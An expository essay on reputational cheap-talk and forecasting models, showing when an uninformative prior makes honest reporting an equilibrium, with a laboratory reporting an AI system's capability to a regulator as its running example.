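# Honest reporting to an evaluator with no prior information

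## The reporting game and the meaning of an uninformative prior

A reporting game is a model from the economics of communication. One party, the sender, knows a quantity called the state and reports a value for it. The other party, the receiver or evaluator, decides how far to believe the report, revises a belief about the state and acts on it. The belief that the evaluator held before the report is called the prior. Much of the theory depends on how much information the prior contains. An evaluator who expected a value near 20 will interpret a report of 30 differently from one who expected nothing in particular. It is not obvious whether the evaluator's lack of expectations makes the sender more honest or only makes the evaluator easier to fool.

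As a running example, suppose a laboratory has built a new AI system and wants to report how long a task the system can complete, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The true length, x, is the state. The laboratory tests the system on a batch of tasks and gets a private estimate, s, which is the signal and differs from x by some error. The laboratory then publishes a number, m, which is read by a regulator or a customer who has little other information about x.

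### What the sender wants

The laboratory might care about looking competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a sender with this motive. The sender receives a signal whose precision depends on the sender's ability, then sends a report. The evaluator later observes the state, compares it with the report, and revises its belief about the sender's ability. The sender's payoff depends only on that revised belief and rises with it. "Ability" here means skill at measuring, so a laboratory with high ability may well have built a weak system. In the main version of the model, the sender does not know its own ability any better than the evaluator does.

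This reputational motive fits a laboratory that expects outside testers to measure the same system within the year and wants its own figure to look good beside theirs.

A laboratory can also care about the number itself. If it sells access to the system, it may want customers to believe that x is higher than it is. If a high x would bring the system under a stricter rule, it may want the regulator to believe that x is lower. This is the directional motive, and Ottaviani and Sørensen call advice of this kind "partisan", as opposed to "professional". The standard model of partisan advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, assumes that the sender and the receiver prefer different actions in every state. The reputational model does not assume this, so any temptation to misreport must come from the information structure, meaning the prior and how signals depend on the state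 and on ability.

Directional motives are fairly common in practice. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, review studies that attribute security analysts' optimism to the hope of winning investment-banking business, to trading commissions, and to the need for access to the firms they cover. One of those studies found that historically optimistic analysts had more successful careers even after controlling for accuracy. A sender can want both to look accurate and to push the number up, but the two motives need separate treatment because a flat prior can remove only the temptation to misreport that comes from wanting to look accurate.

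### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

The laboratory's report is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the evaluator cannot check it on arrival. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from three related models. With verifiable information, the messages available to the sender depend on the state, so some lies are impossible. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits beforehand to a rule for what it will disclose, and in delegation, the receiver commits beforehand to a rule for how it will respond. A bare number on a web page is cheap talk, but attaching every test transcript would bring it closer to verifiable information.

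The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which imposes three conditions:

- the sender's report is the best one available, given how the receiver will respond to each possible report;
- the receiver's action is the best one available, given its belief after the report;
- that belief follows by Bayes' rule from the prior and from the strategy that the sender really uses.

The last condition determines what reports mean. If laboratories always doubled their figures and evaluators knew it, a published 60 would mean 30 and would deceive nobody. To test for honesty, we therefore suppose that the evaluator takes reports at face value, and ask whether a laboratory that measured 30 would do better by publishing a different number. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if, for every possible measurement, the laboratory can't do better by misreporting it.

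Besides any honest equilibrium, a cheap-talk game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the laboratory picks its number without regard to what it measured and the evaluator ignores it. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, because the evaluator ignores every report and the reports contain no information to use. So a proof that an honest equilibrium exists shows that honesty can sustain itself once the evaluator expects it, but not that honesty will come about.

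Partially revealing equilibria lie between these two. In one, the report might convey only whether the task length is above or below 20 hours. How much information the report can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Wolitzky shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists when their interests are identical, and that every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling when their interests are exactly opposed.

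### How a belief absorbs a signal

Most of the results use normal distributions, because the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the prior on x is normal with mean μ and precision ν, where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose also that the signal s is normal around the true x, with precision τ. Anyone who knows the prior and sees s then has as a best estimate

E(x|s) = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν),

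and the belief around that estimate has precision τ + ν. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, use this formula as their benchmark. It is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean, with weights in proportion to their precisions.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4, and a measurement gives 30 hours with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate is then 28, because the measurement is four times as precise as the prior. If the prior standard deviation is 40, the best estimate is 29.98. In the limit as ν goes to zero, it is 30 and no longer depends on the prior.

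### Three forms of flat prior

A flat prior favours no value of the state. The simplest one is uniform on an interval, for example one that makes every length from 1 to 100 hours equally likely and rules out all others. This prior is proper, meaning that it is a probability distribution, and its mean is 50.5 hours. Near a boundary, however, it shifts the estimate away from the measurement, just as a peaked prior would. If measurements have a standard deviation of 2 hours, a measurement of 50 hours leaves the best estimate at 50, but a measurement of 99 hours puts it near 98. This happens because the prior rules out everything above 100, so more of the remaining probability lies below 99 than above it.

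Bending the interval into a circle removes the edges. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen place both the state and the signal on a circle because they want a uniform prior that is a proper distribution and looks the same from every point. A circle suits a compass bearing but is a poor model of a capability measured in hours, since 100 hours would have to be next to 1 hour. It is useful mathematically because it allows a theorem about flat priors without infinite quantities.

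The remaining form is the improper prior, which puts constant weight on the whole real line. Ambrus and Kolb (2021), in *On defining ex ante payoffs in games with diffuse prior*, point out that economists use it widely without a formal definition. A probability density must integrate to one, but a constant integrates over the real line to either infinity or zero, so it cannot be a probability density.

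The usual workaround is to treat the improper prior as a limit. One takes normal priors with a fixed mean and lets their precision go to zero, or takes uniform priors on wider and wider intervals. Ambrus and Kolb state that in any such sequence, the ratio of the probabilities of two parts of a fixed window must approach the ratio of their lengths. This requirement also means that the window's total probability goes to zero. With a normal prior centred on 20 hours and a standard deviation of 10,000, the chance that x lies between 1 and 100 hours is about 0.4%. About half of the probability falls on negative task lengths, which are impossible. The real line is better suited to the logarithm of task length, or to a test score with no fixed floor or ceiling.

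### What an improper prior leaves defined

Even when the prior is improper, the belief after a signal is usually proper. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) shows that this holds when the prior weight of each state times the probability of the observed data in that state has a finite sum over all states. Dividing each product by that sum gives the proper belief. A normal signal meets this condition, and the resulting belief is normal with mean s and precision τ.

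A test that has hit its ceiling does not meet this condition. Suppose the laboratory's hardest task takes 16 hours and the system completes every task. Every very large x makes that outcome practically certain, so the total is infinite, and an evaluator with an improper prior still has no proper belief after reading the result.

Moving from proper priors to their limit is not entirely safe either. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (2026) proves that suitable sequences of proper priors can approximate any improper prior, and that the beliefs after a signal also converge if the limiting belief is proper. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) warns that such approximations only seem to justify improper priors, and that misreading the limit can give completely misleading beliefs.

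A prior can become arbitrarily wide without becoming flat. Suppose the prior mean rises as the prior widens, from 400 hours when the standard deviation is 40 to 40,000 hours when it is 400, and so on. After a measurement of 30 hours (standard deviation 2 again), the best estimate then approaches 31, because inside any fixed window the priors keep sloping upward however wide they become.

The uninformative prior has no mean, because no point on an infinite line is more central than any other. μ drops out of the updating formula only because it is multiplied by ν, which goes to zero.

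The sender's expected payoff before it sees its signal may also have no single value under the flat prior. Measure task length in logarithms, so that zero stands for one hour, and suppose that the laboratory earns 1 if the state is above zero and nothing otherwise, a payoff function that Ambrus and Kolb use as an example. Uniform priors from −n² to n put nearly all their weight below zero, so the expected payoff tends to 0 as n grows. Under uniform priors from −n to n², it tends to 1, although both sequences approach the same flat prior.

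Strategies that treat every part of the line alike, such as "report the signal" or "report the signal plus two", are an exception. If measurement errors and payoffs also look the same everywhere on the line, such a strategy earns the same expected amount in every state, so taking the limit causes no problem. Ambrus and Kolb's main theorem is a rough converse. If a class of strategies includes all of these, payoffs are well defined only if every strategy in the class is close to one of them.

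The undefined payoff is a problem when the laboratory decides whether to run the test, because it has not yet seen s. The laboratory chooses what to publish after seeing s, and the equilibrium condition in Ottaviani and Sørensen compares payoffs given that signal. This comparison requires only the laboratory's belief after seeing s, which is still well defined.

### Flat in hours or flat in logarithms

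An evaluator who claims to know nothing about the length of task a system can do, except that it is between 1 and 100 hours, still has to choose a scale on which the prior is uniform, and the choice can greatly change the resulting probabilities. A prior uniform in hours gives a 91% probability that the length is over 10 hours, which is more than a day's work, since 90 of the 99 hours in the range lie above 10. A prior uniform in the logarithm of hours gives 50%, since 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 in ratio terms.

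Statisticians have long known about this problem. Laplace defended the uniform prior with the principle of insufficient reason, which gives any two values equal weight in the absence of further information. The principle does not determine which quantity should have the uniform prior. Harold Jeffreys later proposed a rule that yields the same prior whatever unit one starts from, and Ambrus and Kolb note that his rule gives the uniform prior for a normal signal with known variance and unknown mean.

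In the example, the rule gives a prior that is flat in hours if the laboratory's error is the same number of hours for short and long tasks, and flat in the logarithm of hours if the error is a constant percentage. Percentage errors seem more plausible for task lengths, which would favour the logarithm. But the prior then depends on which test the laboratory ran, which is odd because it is meant to represent the evaluator's ignorance about the system.

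The choice of unit hardly matters when the signal is precise. After a measurement of 30 hours with a standard deviation of 2, the two flat priors give best estimates that differ by about 0.13 hours. With a standard deviation of 5, the gap is about 0.9 hours. The unit still has a large effect when the signal is vague. If the evaluator learns only that the length exceeds 10 hours, the average is 55 hours under the prior flat in hours and 39 under the prior flat in logarithms.

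### Two meanings of an honest report

"Report honestly" can mean "report your signal" or "report your best estimate of the state", and the literature uses both. In *Reputational cheap talk*, the truthful report is the signal s. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen define the honest forecast as the posterior expectation E(x|s), which combines the signal with the prior. With the prior centred on 20 hours and the measurement of 30, an honest laboratory publishes 30 if it reports its signal and 28 if it reports its best estimate.

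An evaluator who knows the convention and the parameters learns the same thing from either number. Marinovic and colleagues give the formula for recovering the signal from a best estimate f, s = [(τ + ν)f − νμ]/τ, which turns 28 back into 30. But an evaluator who confuses the conventions will reach the wrong estimate. If she mistakes the 28 for a raw measurement, she will average it with the prior a second time and get 26.4. If she mistakes a raw 30 for a finished estimate, she will believe 30 when the evidence supports 28.

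The convention also affects what later checks can prove. A best estimate is uncorrelated with its own error, so nobody can predict from the report alone whether it will turn out too high or too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a raw signal, by contrast, has a positive covariance of 1/τ with its error. High measurements are high partly by luck, and on average they overshoot. If a laboratory publishes its raw measurements, an auditor who finds that its highest figures tend to be too high has not shown that it lied.

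The reports under the two instructions differ by ν(s − μ)/(τ + ν). Unless the signal happens to equal the prior mean, this difference is zero only when ν = 0. In that case the raw signal is the best estimate, and "honest" has a single meaning. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that forecasters typically share some information about the variable beforehand, so ν is rarely zero in their field.

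## When a flat prior makes honest reporting an equilibrium

With a flat prior, a sender who reports its signal also reports its best estimate of the state, but it might still prefer to report some other number. *Reputational cheap talk*, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, studies a sender who wants only to look accurate. In its "uniform location experiment", the state and the signal lie on a circle, the prior is uniform, and the signal scatters symmetrically around the true state. The paper proves (Proposition 3) that honest reporting of the signal is then an equilibrium, whatever the evaluator first believes about the sender's ability and for any payoff that rises with ability.

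### The proof on a circle

Compass bearings lie on a circle. Suppose a surveyor measures a bearing of 30 degrees and considers reporting 28 instead. Half of all surveyors are precise, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and half are careless, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Neither he nor the evaluator knows which kind he is.

The evaluator takes the report m as his signal. Later she learns the true bearing x and revises her belief about his ability t by Bayes' rule:

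p(t|m, x) = p(t) · g(|m − x| | t) / g(|m − x|).

Here p(t) is her earlier belief about his ability, g(·|t) is the density of errors at ability t, and g(·) is the average of those densities over all abilities. The report and the true bearing affect her updated belief only through the distance between them. An error of 1 degree raises the probability that the surveyor is precise from 50% to 71%, and an error of 3 degrees lowers it to 6%. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in general that a larger error is always worse news about ability.

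The surveyor does not know x when he reports. Because the prior favours no bearing, his belief after measuring has the same shape as the measurement error. That belief is symmetric and peaks at 30 degrees.

We can compare the two reports by pairing each bearing closer to 30 than to 28 with its mirror image on the other side of 29. For example, 31 pairs with 27. If he reports 30, he is off by 1 degree when the truth is 31 and by 3 degrees when it is 27. Reporting 28 swaps these errors. Given his measurement, 31 is about 4.2 times as likely as 27, so he would rather have the small error at 31. Averaged over this pair, the evaluator's confidence that he is precise is 59% if he reports 30 and 18% if he reports 28.

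Every other pair favours the honest report in the same way, and adding up the pairs gives the theorem. Write W(m|x) for the reputational payoff of report m when the state is x, q(x|s) for the sender's belief about the state after signal s, and V(m|s) for the payoff it then expects from reporting m. If H is the half of the circle closer to s than to m,

V(s|s) − V(m|s) = ∫ over H of [W(s|x) − W(m|x)] · [q(x|s) − q(x|m)] dx.

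Inside H, the first bracket is never negative, because s is closer to x than m is. The second is never negative either, because x is at least as likely after a signal of s as after a signal of m. So no report does better than the honest one. We need the flat prior only to make the sender's belief symmetric around its signal. A prior with a peak at 20 degrees would shift that belief downward and could make 27 more likely than 31.

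### From the circle to a line

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) point out in *Professional Advice* that the result still holds if you cut the circle open and straighten it into an interval, but the noise then has to wrap around the ends. On a scale from 1 to 100 hours, a system with a true task length of 99 hours would sometimes be measured at 2 hours, which is implausible for a real test.

With ordinary noise on an interval, exactly honest reporting is not an equilibrium because of the edges. A laboratory that measures 99 hours gains by reporting a little less, because the upper limit makes its best estimate lower than its measurement, but one that measures 50 hours gains practically nothing by adjusting its report.

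An improper flat prior on the real line has no edges. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen assume normal errors and a normal prior. They show that if the evaluator can infer the signal from the report, the sender does best by making the evaluator believe the signal was E(x|s), the sender's own best estimate. The temptation to misreport is therefore the gap between the signal and the best estimate, ν(s − μ)/(τ + ν).

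In the earlier example, the prior mean is 20 hours and the laboratory measures 30, with a standard deviation of 2. If the prior has a standard deviation of 4 hours, the laboratory would like the evaluator to think it had measured 28. If the prior's standard deviation is 40, the laboratory would like to shift its reported measurement by only about a minute and a half, and if it is 400, by less than a second. The gain from shading shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the shift, because expected reputation is nearly flat around its peak. Reporting is exactly honest only in the limit of an infinitely wide prior, but under a very wide prior even a slight dislike of lying would keep a laboratory honest.

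The prior mean must stay fixed as the priors widen toward a flat one. Under the priors whose mean rises as they widen, a laboratory that measured 30 would still want the evaluator to believe it had measured 31.

A flat prior also produces honesty in a forecasting contest. Imagine that a very large number of testing firms measure the same system and a prize goes to the firm whose figure is closest to the truth, with ties sharing it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a firm with signal s that submits c expects to win an amount proportional to

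q(c|s) / g(c|c).

The numerator is the density the firm's belief assigns to c. The denominator is the density of rival forecasts at c when c is the truth, so it measures how many winners would share the prize. If the prior is improper and all rivals report their signals, their forecasts scatter around the truth in the same way wherever the truth lies. The denominator is then constant, and the firm maximizes the numerator by submitting its own signal. With an informative prior, rivals' forecasts would bunch around the prior mean, and the firm would profit by moving its own forecast further from that mean.

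Laboratories may compete without a contest, each simply wanting a better reputation than its rivals. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this does not change how they report if the rivals' signals are independent given the state and their abilities, and if each laboratory's payoff is an expected value over those abilities. The theorem for a single surveyor then extends to several.

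### Two states and a roughly even prior

When a test has only two outcomes, the prior does not have to be flat. Suppose the state is high if a system can complete a given 40-hour task and low if it cannot, and the laboratory's test shows a pass or a fail. At ability t, between 0 and 1, the test is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so it is no better than a coin toss at t = 0 and always right at t = 1. Let E be the expected ability.

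If the evaluator believes the laboratory, a correct report raises the laboratory's reputation and an incorrect one lowers it, by amounts that do not depend on which state is true. The laboratory therefore reports whichever state it thinks more likely. It reports honestly after both test outcomes only if the test is strong enough to outweigh the prior. By Bayes' rule, the prior probability of the high state must then lie between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2.

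With E = 0.4, the test is right 70% of the time and honest reporting is an equilibrium for any prior from 0.3 to 0.7. At a prior of 0.6, a laboratory whose system fails the test gives the high state a 39% chance, so it reports the failure. At a prior of 0.8, it gives the high state a 63% chance after a failure and would rather report a pass.

Honest reporting is easier to sustain in the discrete model because even the smallest lie is large. The laboratory must report a fail as a pass, whereas on a continuous scale it could misstate its result by a minute. Ottaviani and Sørensen regard full revelation in the discrete model as an artifact of discrete signals, and prove that it generally fails when signals are continuous.

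An evaluator can't get the same tolerance by asking a yes-or-no question about a continuous measurement. Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that, with a normal prior and normal noise, truthful answers of "above" or "below" are an equilibrium only if the cutoff is the prior mean. With any other cutoff, a laboratory that measures a value close to it would give whichever answer is more likely under the prior.

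### Honesty that comes from the signal

Proposition 2 of *Reputational cheap talk* gives another honest equilibrium, which does not depend on a flat prior. In the "dichotomous experiment", the signal equals the state exactly with probability t, the sender's ability. Otherwise it is a random draw independent of the state. The prior can have any shape, as long as no single value has positive probability.

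Suppose that the laboratory's test either finds the exact task length, with probability 0.4, or breaks and returns a random number between 1 and 100 hours. The prior is the peaked one, with a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4. The test returns 30 hours. Since 30 is far into the tail of the prior, the laboratory thinks there is only a 22% chance that the test worked. It still does best to report 30, because any other exact figure has probability zero of being right. The evaluator gives credit only for an exact match, because only a working test could produce one.

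This result relies on the precision of a good signal instead of the flat prior used on the circle. It requires a test that is sometimes perfect and an evaluator who later learns the state without error. Most capability tests have some error even when they go well, so the flat-prior result is more relevant to a laboratory's report.

### The premises behind the flat-prior result

Besides the flat prior itself, the theorem on the circle has five premises:

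- the sender cares only about its reputation for ability;
- the evaluator later observes the state;
- errors are symmetric, and small errors are more likely than large ones;
- the sender does not know its own ability;
- the sender and the evaluator start from the same prior.

The first premise can be relaxed to let the sender care about the accuracy of the resulting decision as well as its reputation, as in a model in *Professional Advice*. With an informative prior, any weight on reputation prevents full honesty. Under a flat prior, reporting the signal is best for both accuracy and reputation, so a sender with both motives still reports it. A motive to push the report in one direction would still undermine honesty, because it acts the same way after every signal and a flat prior does not offset it.

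It also matters that the reward is the evaluator's belief itself. Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing, each of whom wants only to be chosen. The state is uniform between −1 and 1, and the judge has a rough signal of her own that rules out any report too far from it. If her signal can be off by up to 0.5, a quack who claims 0 passes this check half the time, while one who claims 1 passes a quarter of the time. Moderate claims are therefore safer even though the prior is uniform.

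If the judge tosses a coin whenever both reports survive, Hörner and Onuchic find the same bias towards moderate reports that Ottaviani and Sørensen found. In the judge's best equilibrium, she instead favours the more extreme surviving report just enough to cancel this bias, and the expert tells the truth. The expert stays truthful under non-uniform priors, although the quack then makes fewer extreme claims. A flat prior is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty when the reward depends on a choice that the judge can make in more than one way. The paper's main application is to people who compare the answers of two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts.

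If nobody ever measures the state, the evaluator has only the report to judge by. On the circle with a uniform prior, a laboratory of any ability is equally likely to observe any signal, so the report alone is no evidence of ability. The laboratory's reputation stays the same whatever it reports, which leaves it indifferent among all reports. Honesty is an equilibrium only because lying brings no gain, and even the slightest motive to shift the report in one direction would end the equilibrium. In the related model in *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find no informative equilibrium without a later observation of the state, except when the prior mean is at a neutral point where the sender is again indifferent.

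The later observation can be noisy, however. *The strategy of professional forecasting* includes a version of the model in which the market sees the state plus an independent error, and the sender's incentives keep the same form. Under a flat prior, the signal is the best prediction of both the state and the noisy measurement. An outside test with errors is therefore enough to support honest reporting, provided the errors are not biased in a direction the laboratory can foresee.

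The premise about the shape of the errors is harder to relax. In the main model of *Professional Advice*, the state x and the signal s both lie between −1 and 1, and a sender of ability t receives a signal with density (1 + stx)/2. A signal of 0.5 is mild evidence for a high state, and under a uniform prior it makes x = 1 the most likely value, rather than x = 0.5. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the sender cannot report even a short range of signals honestly in equilibrium, whatever the prior, and that no equilibrium uses more than two distinct messages. A test whose result is only more or less encouraging, and does not estimate the state, would have this problem.

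Honest reporting can also fail to be an equilibrium when errors are lopsided. Suppose careless laboratories usually underestimate their systems because they fail to draw out the full capability, while good laboratories are right on average. A report that later proves too low then suggests carelessness, so every laboratory would gain by adding a little to its measurement, wherever on the scale that measurement lies. If the evaluator expects the addition and subtracts it, laboratories are again tempted to add. A flat prior does not remove this temptation, because it comes from how errors vary with ability.

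Ottaviani and Sørensen state in *Reputational cheap talk* that honest reporting of the signal remains an equilibrium in both special cases, the uniform prior and the dichotomous experiment, when the sender knows its own ability. On the circle, a surveyor who knows he is precise holds a narrower belief than a careless one, but both beliefs peak at the signal. The sender cannot also credibly report its ability, because every sender would claim the highest. In this equilibrium, a laboratory that publishes "30 hours, give or take 2" can be honest about the 30, but the evaluator learns nothing from the stated precision unless it can check it.

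When the priors differ, the laboratory's own prior can tempt it to report something other than its measurement. The evaluator's prior about the task length doesn't affect her judgement of ability, because she waits for the true length and looks at the error. Suppose the laboratory has private grounds, perhaps from earlier systems, to expect about 20 hours with a standard deviation of 4, while the evaluator has a flat prior. After measuring 30 hours, the laboratory's best estimate is 28. If the evaluator takes the report for a raw measurement and judges it by the error, the laboratory does best to publish 28. Ottaviani and Sørensen note this outcome in *The strategy of professional forecasting* for a market that mistakes a forecaster's message for the forecaster's private signal.

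The evaluator is then wrong about what the laboratory measured but still reaches the right estimate for the system. All the evidence together supports 28, and because her own prior is flat, she does not average that figure with anything. If she shared the laboratory's prior and made the same mistake, she would count that prior twice. Her lack of information protects her only while she cannot reconstruct the laboratory's private grounds. If she could, she would work back from 28 to 30 and judge the laboratory by the 30, and the laboratory would want to shade its report further.

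### Other equilibria under the same prior

Even when every premise holds, babbling remains an equilibrium, as in any cheap-talk game, so the evaluator may still get uninformative reports. According to *Learning from Experts* (2008), babbling is the only equilibrium in models of advisers who care about the decision when the conflict of interest is severe enough, and in the reputational model when the prior is concentrated enough. A flat prior avoids that concentration.

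The two-state model also has a partly honest equilibrium. At a prior of 0.6 and an expected ability of 0.4, a laboratory whose system passes the test always reports a pass, and one whose system fails admits it two-thirds of the time. An evaluator who hears "pass" should put the chance of the high state at 69%, compared with 78% if the laboratory were fully honest. As the prior approaches 0.5, failing laboratories admit failure less often in this equilibrium, and at 0.5 it becomes babbling. The honest equilibrium also exists at 0.5, so an even prior does not determine which one the two sides will play.

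The laboratory also has little reason to steer towards the honest equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *Reputational cheap talk* that if the laboratory's payoff is linear in ability, its expected reputation before it measures anything is the same in every equilibrium, because Bayesian beliefs do not change on average. Babbling harms the evaluator, who loses information about both the system and the laboratory.

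## How an informative prior breaks honest reporting

A sender who wants to look accurate has no reason to misreport to an evaluator with a flat prior, but most evaluators already have some expectation. For example, a regulator who has followed earlier systems may expect the next one to handle tasks of about 20 hours, and the laboratory probably expects much the same. If they share this prior, a laboratory that cares only about its reputation has a reason to publish a number closer to 20 than its own estimate.

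### The pull toward the prior mean

Suppose the evaluator expects the laboratory to publish its best estimate, E(x|s). She knows the prior, so she can infer the measurement from the published number. When she later learns the true length, she compares it with that measurement, because the laboratory's skill affects only the measurement.

The laboratory, as already noted, would like her to think that it had measured E(x|s), where it expects the truth to lie. To make her think so, it must publish the number that an honest laboratory would publish after measuring E(x|s). Ottaviani and Sørensen derive this report in *The strategy of professional forecasting*:

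d(s) = ks + (1 − k)μ, with k = (τ/(τ + ν))².

An honest report gives the measurement a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In the shaded report, that weight is applied twice, first when the laboratory forms its belief and again when it presents that belief as a measurement.

Suppose we measure the state from the prior mean in units of the test's standard deviation, so that μ = 0 and τ = 1. In the running example, one unit is 2 hours and zero is 20 hours, so a measurement of s = 3 means 26 hours. With ν = 0.25, which corresponds to the earlier prior standard deviation of 4 hours, the honest estimate is 2.4 and the shaded report is 1.92. With ν = 0.01, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 20 hours, the honest estimate is 2.97 and the shaded report is 2.94.

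Marinovic and colleagues assume that reputation falls with the squared error. When ν = 0.25 and the laboratory publishes 2.4, the evaluator infers a measurement of 3, and the laboratory expects the squared difference between that figure and the truth to be 1.16. If it shades its report to 1.92, she infers 2.4, and the expected squared error falls to 0.80. When ν = 0.01, shading lowers it only from 0.991 to 0.990.

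The laboratory wants credit for a measurement as good as its final judgement. It is not trying to make the evaluator think the system is weak, because after a measurement of −3 it would raise its report by the same amount.

A rational evaluator will expect the shading and correct for it. But if she reads 1.92 as a measurement of 3, the laboratory gains by publishing 1.54, and if she corrects for that too, it gains by publishing 1.23. Under any rule that lets her recover the measurement s, the laboratory prefers to publish the report she would read as a measurement of E(x|s). So no fully revealing strategy can be an equilibrium.

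### How general the failure is

This result extends beyond normal distributions. Proposition 1 of *Reputational cheap talk*, also by Ottaviani and Sørensen, covers any model in which the density of the signal varies smoothly and the signal and the state together carry some information about ability. Honest reporting is then impossible, even over a short range of signals, for an "open and dense" set of priors and payoff functions. "Dense" means that wherever honesty works, an arbitrarily small change to the prior and the payoff function can make it fail. "Open" means that wherever honesty fails, it still fails after any small enough change.

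The proof starts from the fact that, for the sender to report honestly, the expected gain from raising the report slightly must be zero after every signal. This gain is an average over the possible states, weighted by the sender's belief. If the average is zero under one prior, moving a little prior weight towards states in which a higher report would help the sender's reputation makes it positive. On the circle, the uniform prior keeps the average at zero after every signal because it is symmetric, but hardly any other prior does.

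Proposition 1 gives neither the direction nor the size of the temptation. For the direction, Ottaviani and Sørensen write the marginal gain from raising the report as a covariance:

V′(s) = cov[v(t), ∂ log f(s|x, t)/∂s − ∂ log f(s|x)/∂s | s].

Here v(t) is the payoff from being known to have ability t, and f is the density of the signal. The difference of derivatives is the rate at which raising the report shifts the evaluator's belief towards ability t. If a higher report tends to shift that belief towards high abilities, the sender is tempted to raise the report.

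Proposition 5 applies this to a state on the real line, with a symmetric prior that has a single peak at μ. Measurement errors are again symmetric, and small ones are more likely than large ones. A sender with a signal above μ then always gains by lowering its report a little, and one with a signal below μ gains by raising it. Suppose the prior peaks at 20 hours and the laboratory measures 30. A true length of 29 is then more likely than one of 31, because 29 is closer to the peak, so the laboratory gains by reporting slightly less than 30.

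In other models, where a signal is only more or less encouraging, such as the one with density (1 + stx)/2, a prior that leans strongly to one side gives every sender an incentive to shade its report towards that side, whatever it observed. In a two-state version of that model, the sender then can't convey any information in equilibrium.

A measurement whose quality does not depend on the sender is an exception. If every laboratory runs the same automated benchmark, the score is evidence about the system but not about the laboratory's skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium in which the sender reports such a measurement truthfully and conveys nothing about its private tests. If the sender also tries to convey some of those tests' results, truthful reporting of the score breaks down too, because the score changes what the evaluator expects the tests to show.

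### What a report can still convey

Since a fully revealing report is impossible, an equilibrium report must group different measurements together. In the normal model, the laboratory still truthfully answers the earlier question of whether its measurement was above or below the prior mean. If it measured more than 20 hours, it thinks the truth is probably also above 20, and "above" earns the better reputation when the truth is above 20. A laboratory that measured exactly 20 is indifferent between the two messages.

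The evaluator can turn each message into a best estimate of the state. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate these estimates as

μ ± √(2τ/(πν(τ + ν))).

With ν = 0.25, this is 1.43 units on either side of the mean, or about 22.9 and 17.1 hours. A laboratory that measured 26 hours and one that measured 20.1 both convey 22.9 hours.

These estimates have no slant, since the truth averages 22.9 hours when the message is "above", but the evaluator loses precision. The variance of the two-message estimate is 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of an honest estimate, for any τ and ν. In the example, an honest report would explain 3.2 of the prior variance of 4, and the two-message report explains 2.04.

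### The break at the limit

The 64% share stays the same as the prior becomes flatter. With ν = 0.01, the prior variance is 100. An honest report would reduce the evaluator's variance to 0.99, while a report of "above" or "below" reduces it only to 37. Yet a laboratory that measured 3 would move its report only 0.03 away from the honest one if she believed the report was honest.

Exact honesty thus fails for every positive ν and is possible at ν = 0, although the distortion shrinks to zero as ν approaches 0. The loss of information may be smaller than in the two-message equilibrium, because equilibria with more messages may exist and convey more.

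The break also depends on a sender that cares about nothing except its reputation. Marinovic and colleagues study forecasters who care about both reputation and a prize for the closest forecast, with θ as the weight on reputation relative to the prize. They find an equilibrium in which the evaluator can recover every signal, provided that

θ < τ(τ + ν)/(2ν).

In the units used here, the limit is 2.5 when ν = 0.25 and 50.5 when ν = 0.01. As the prior flattens, less and less interest in the prize is enough to restore full revelation. With equal weights (θ = 1), a laboratory that measured 3 publishes 1.59 under the sharper prior and 2.91 under the flatter one. So the discontinuity matters mostly to the pure theory, and a sender with mixed motives reports almost honestly when the prior is almost flat.

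### Senders who exaggerate

A contest for the closest forecast pushes reports away from the prior mean, where rivals' forecasts bunch. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in equilibrium each firm gives its own signal the weight

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν),

which is larger than the honest weight τ/(τ + ν). With ν = 0.25, a firm that measured 3 submits 2.49 instead of 2.4. If its rivals were all honest, it would go further and submit 2.53. When the prior is more than about 1.62 times as precise as the signal, a firm facing honest rivals has no best forecast at all, because it always gains by moving further out. In equilibrium, the rivals spread out enough to stop this.

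An evaluator who knows the rule can undo the exaggeration, so a contest distorts the published numbers without destroying the information in them. The effects of reputation and competition can also cancel out. With ν = 0.25, forecasters publish their honest estimates when θ is exactly 0.1, but any other value of θ biases their forecasts in one direction or the other.

Contests over yes-or-no events have a similar problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) credits Lichtendahl and Winkler with the first proof that forecasters maximizing their chance of winning push their probabilities towards the extremes. The paper finds that this exaggeration can persist in larger competitions, though under some conditions forecasters remain approximately truthful.

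A sender that knows its own ability can also exaggerate out of concern for its reputation alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the sender exaggerates if the evaluator expects a best estimate (Proposition 6), but still shades its report towards the mean if she expects the raw signal.

Skilled senders rely more on their own measurements, so their best estimates vary more. Suppose the prior has a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 4 hours, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 hour at a precise laboratory and 4 hours at a careless one. The precise laboratory is then about 14 times as likely as the careless one to arrive at a best estimate of 30 hours. An evaluator who knows the prior can therefore treat an estimate far from the prior mean as evidence of skill, even before learning the true value.

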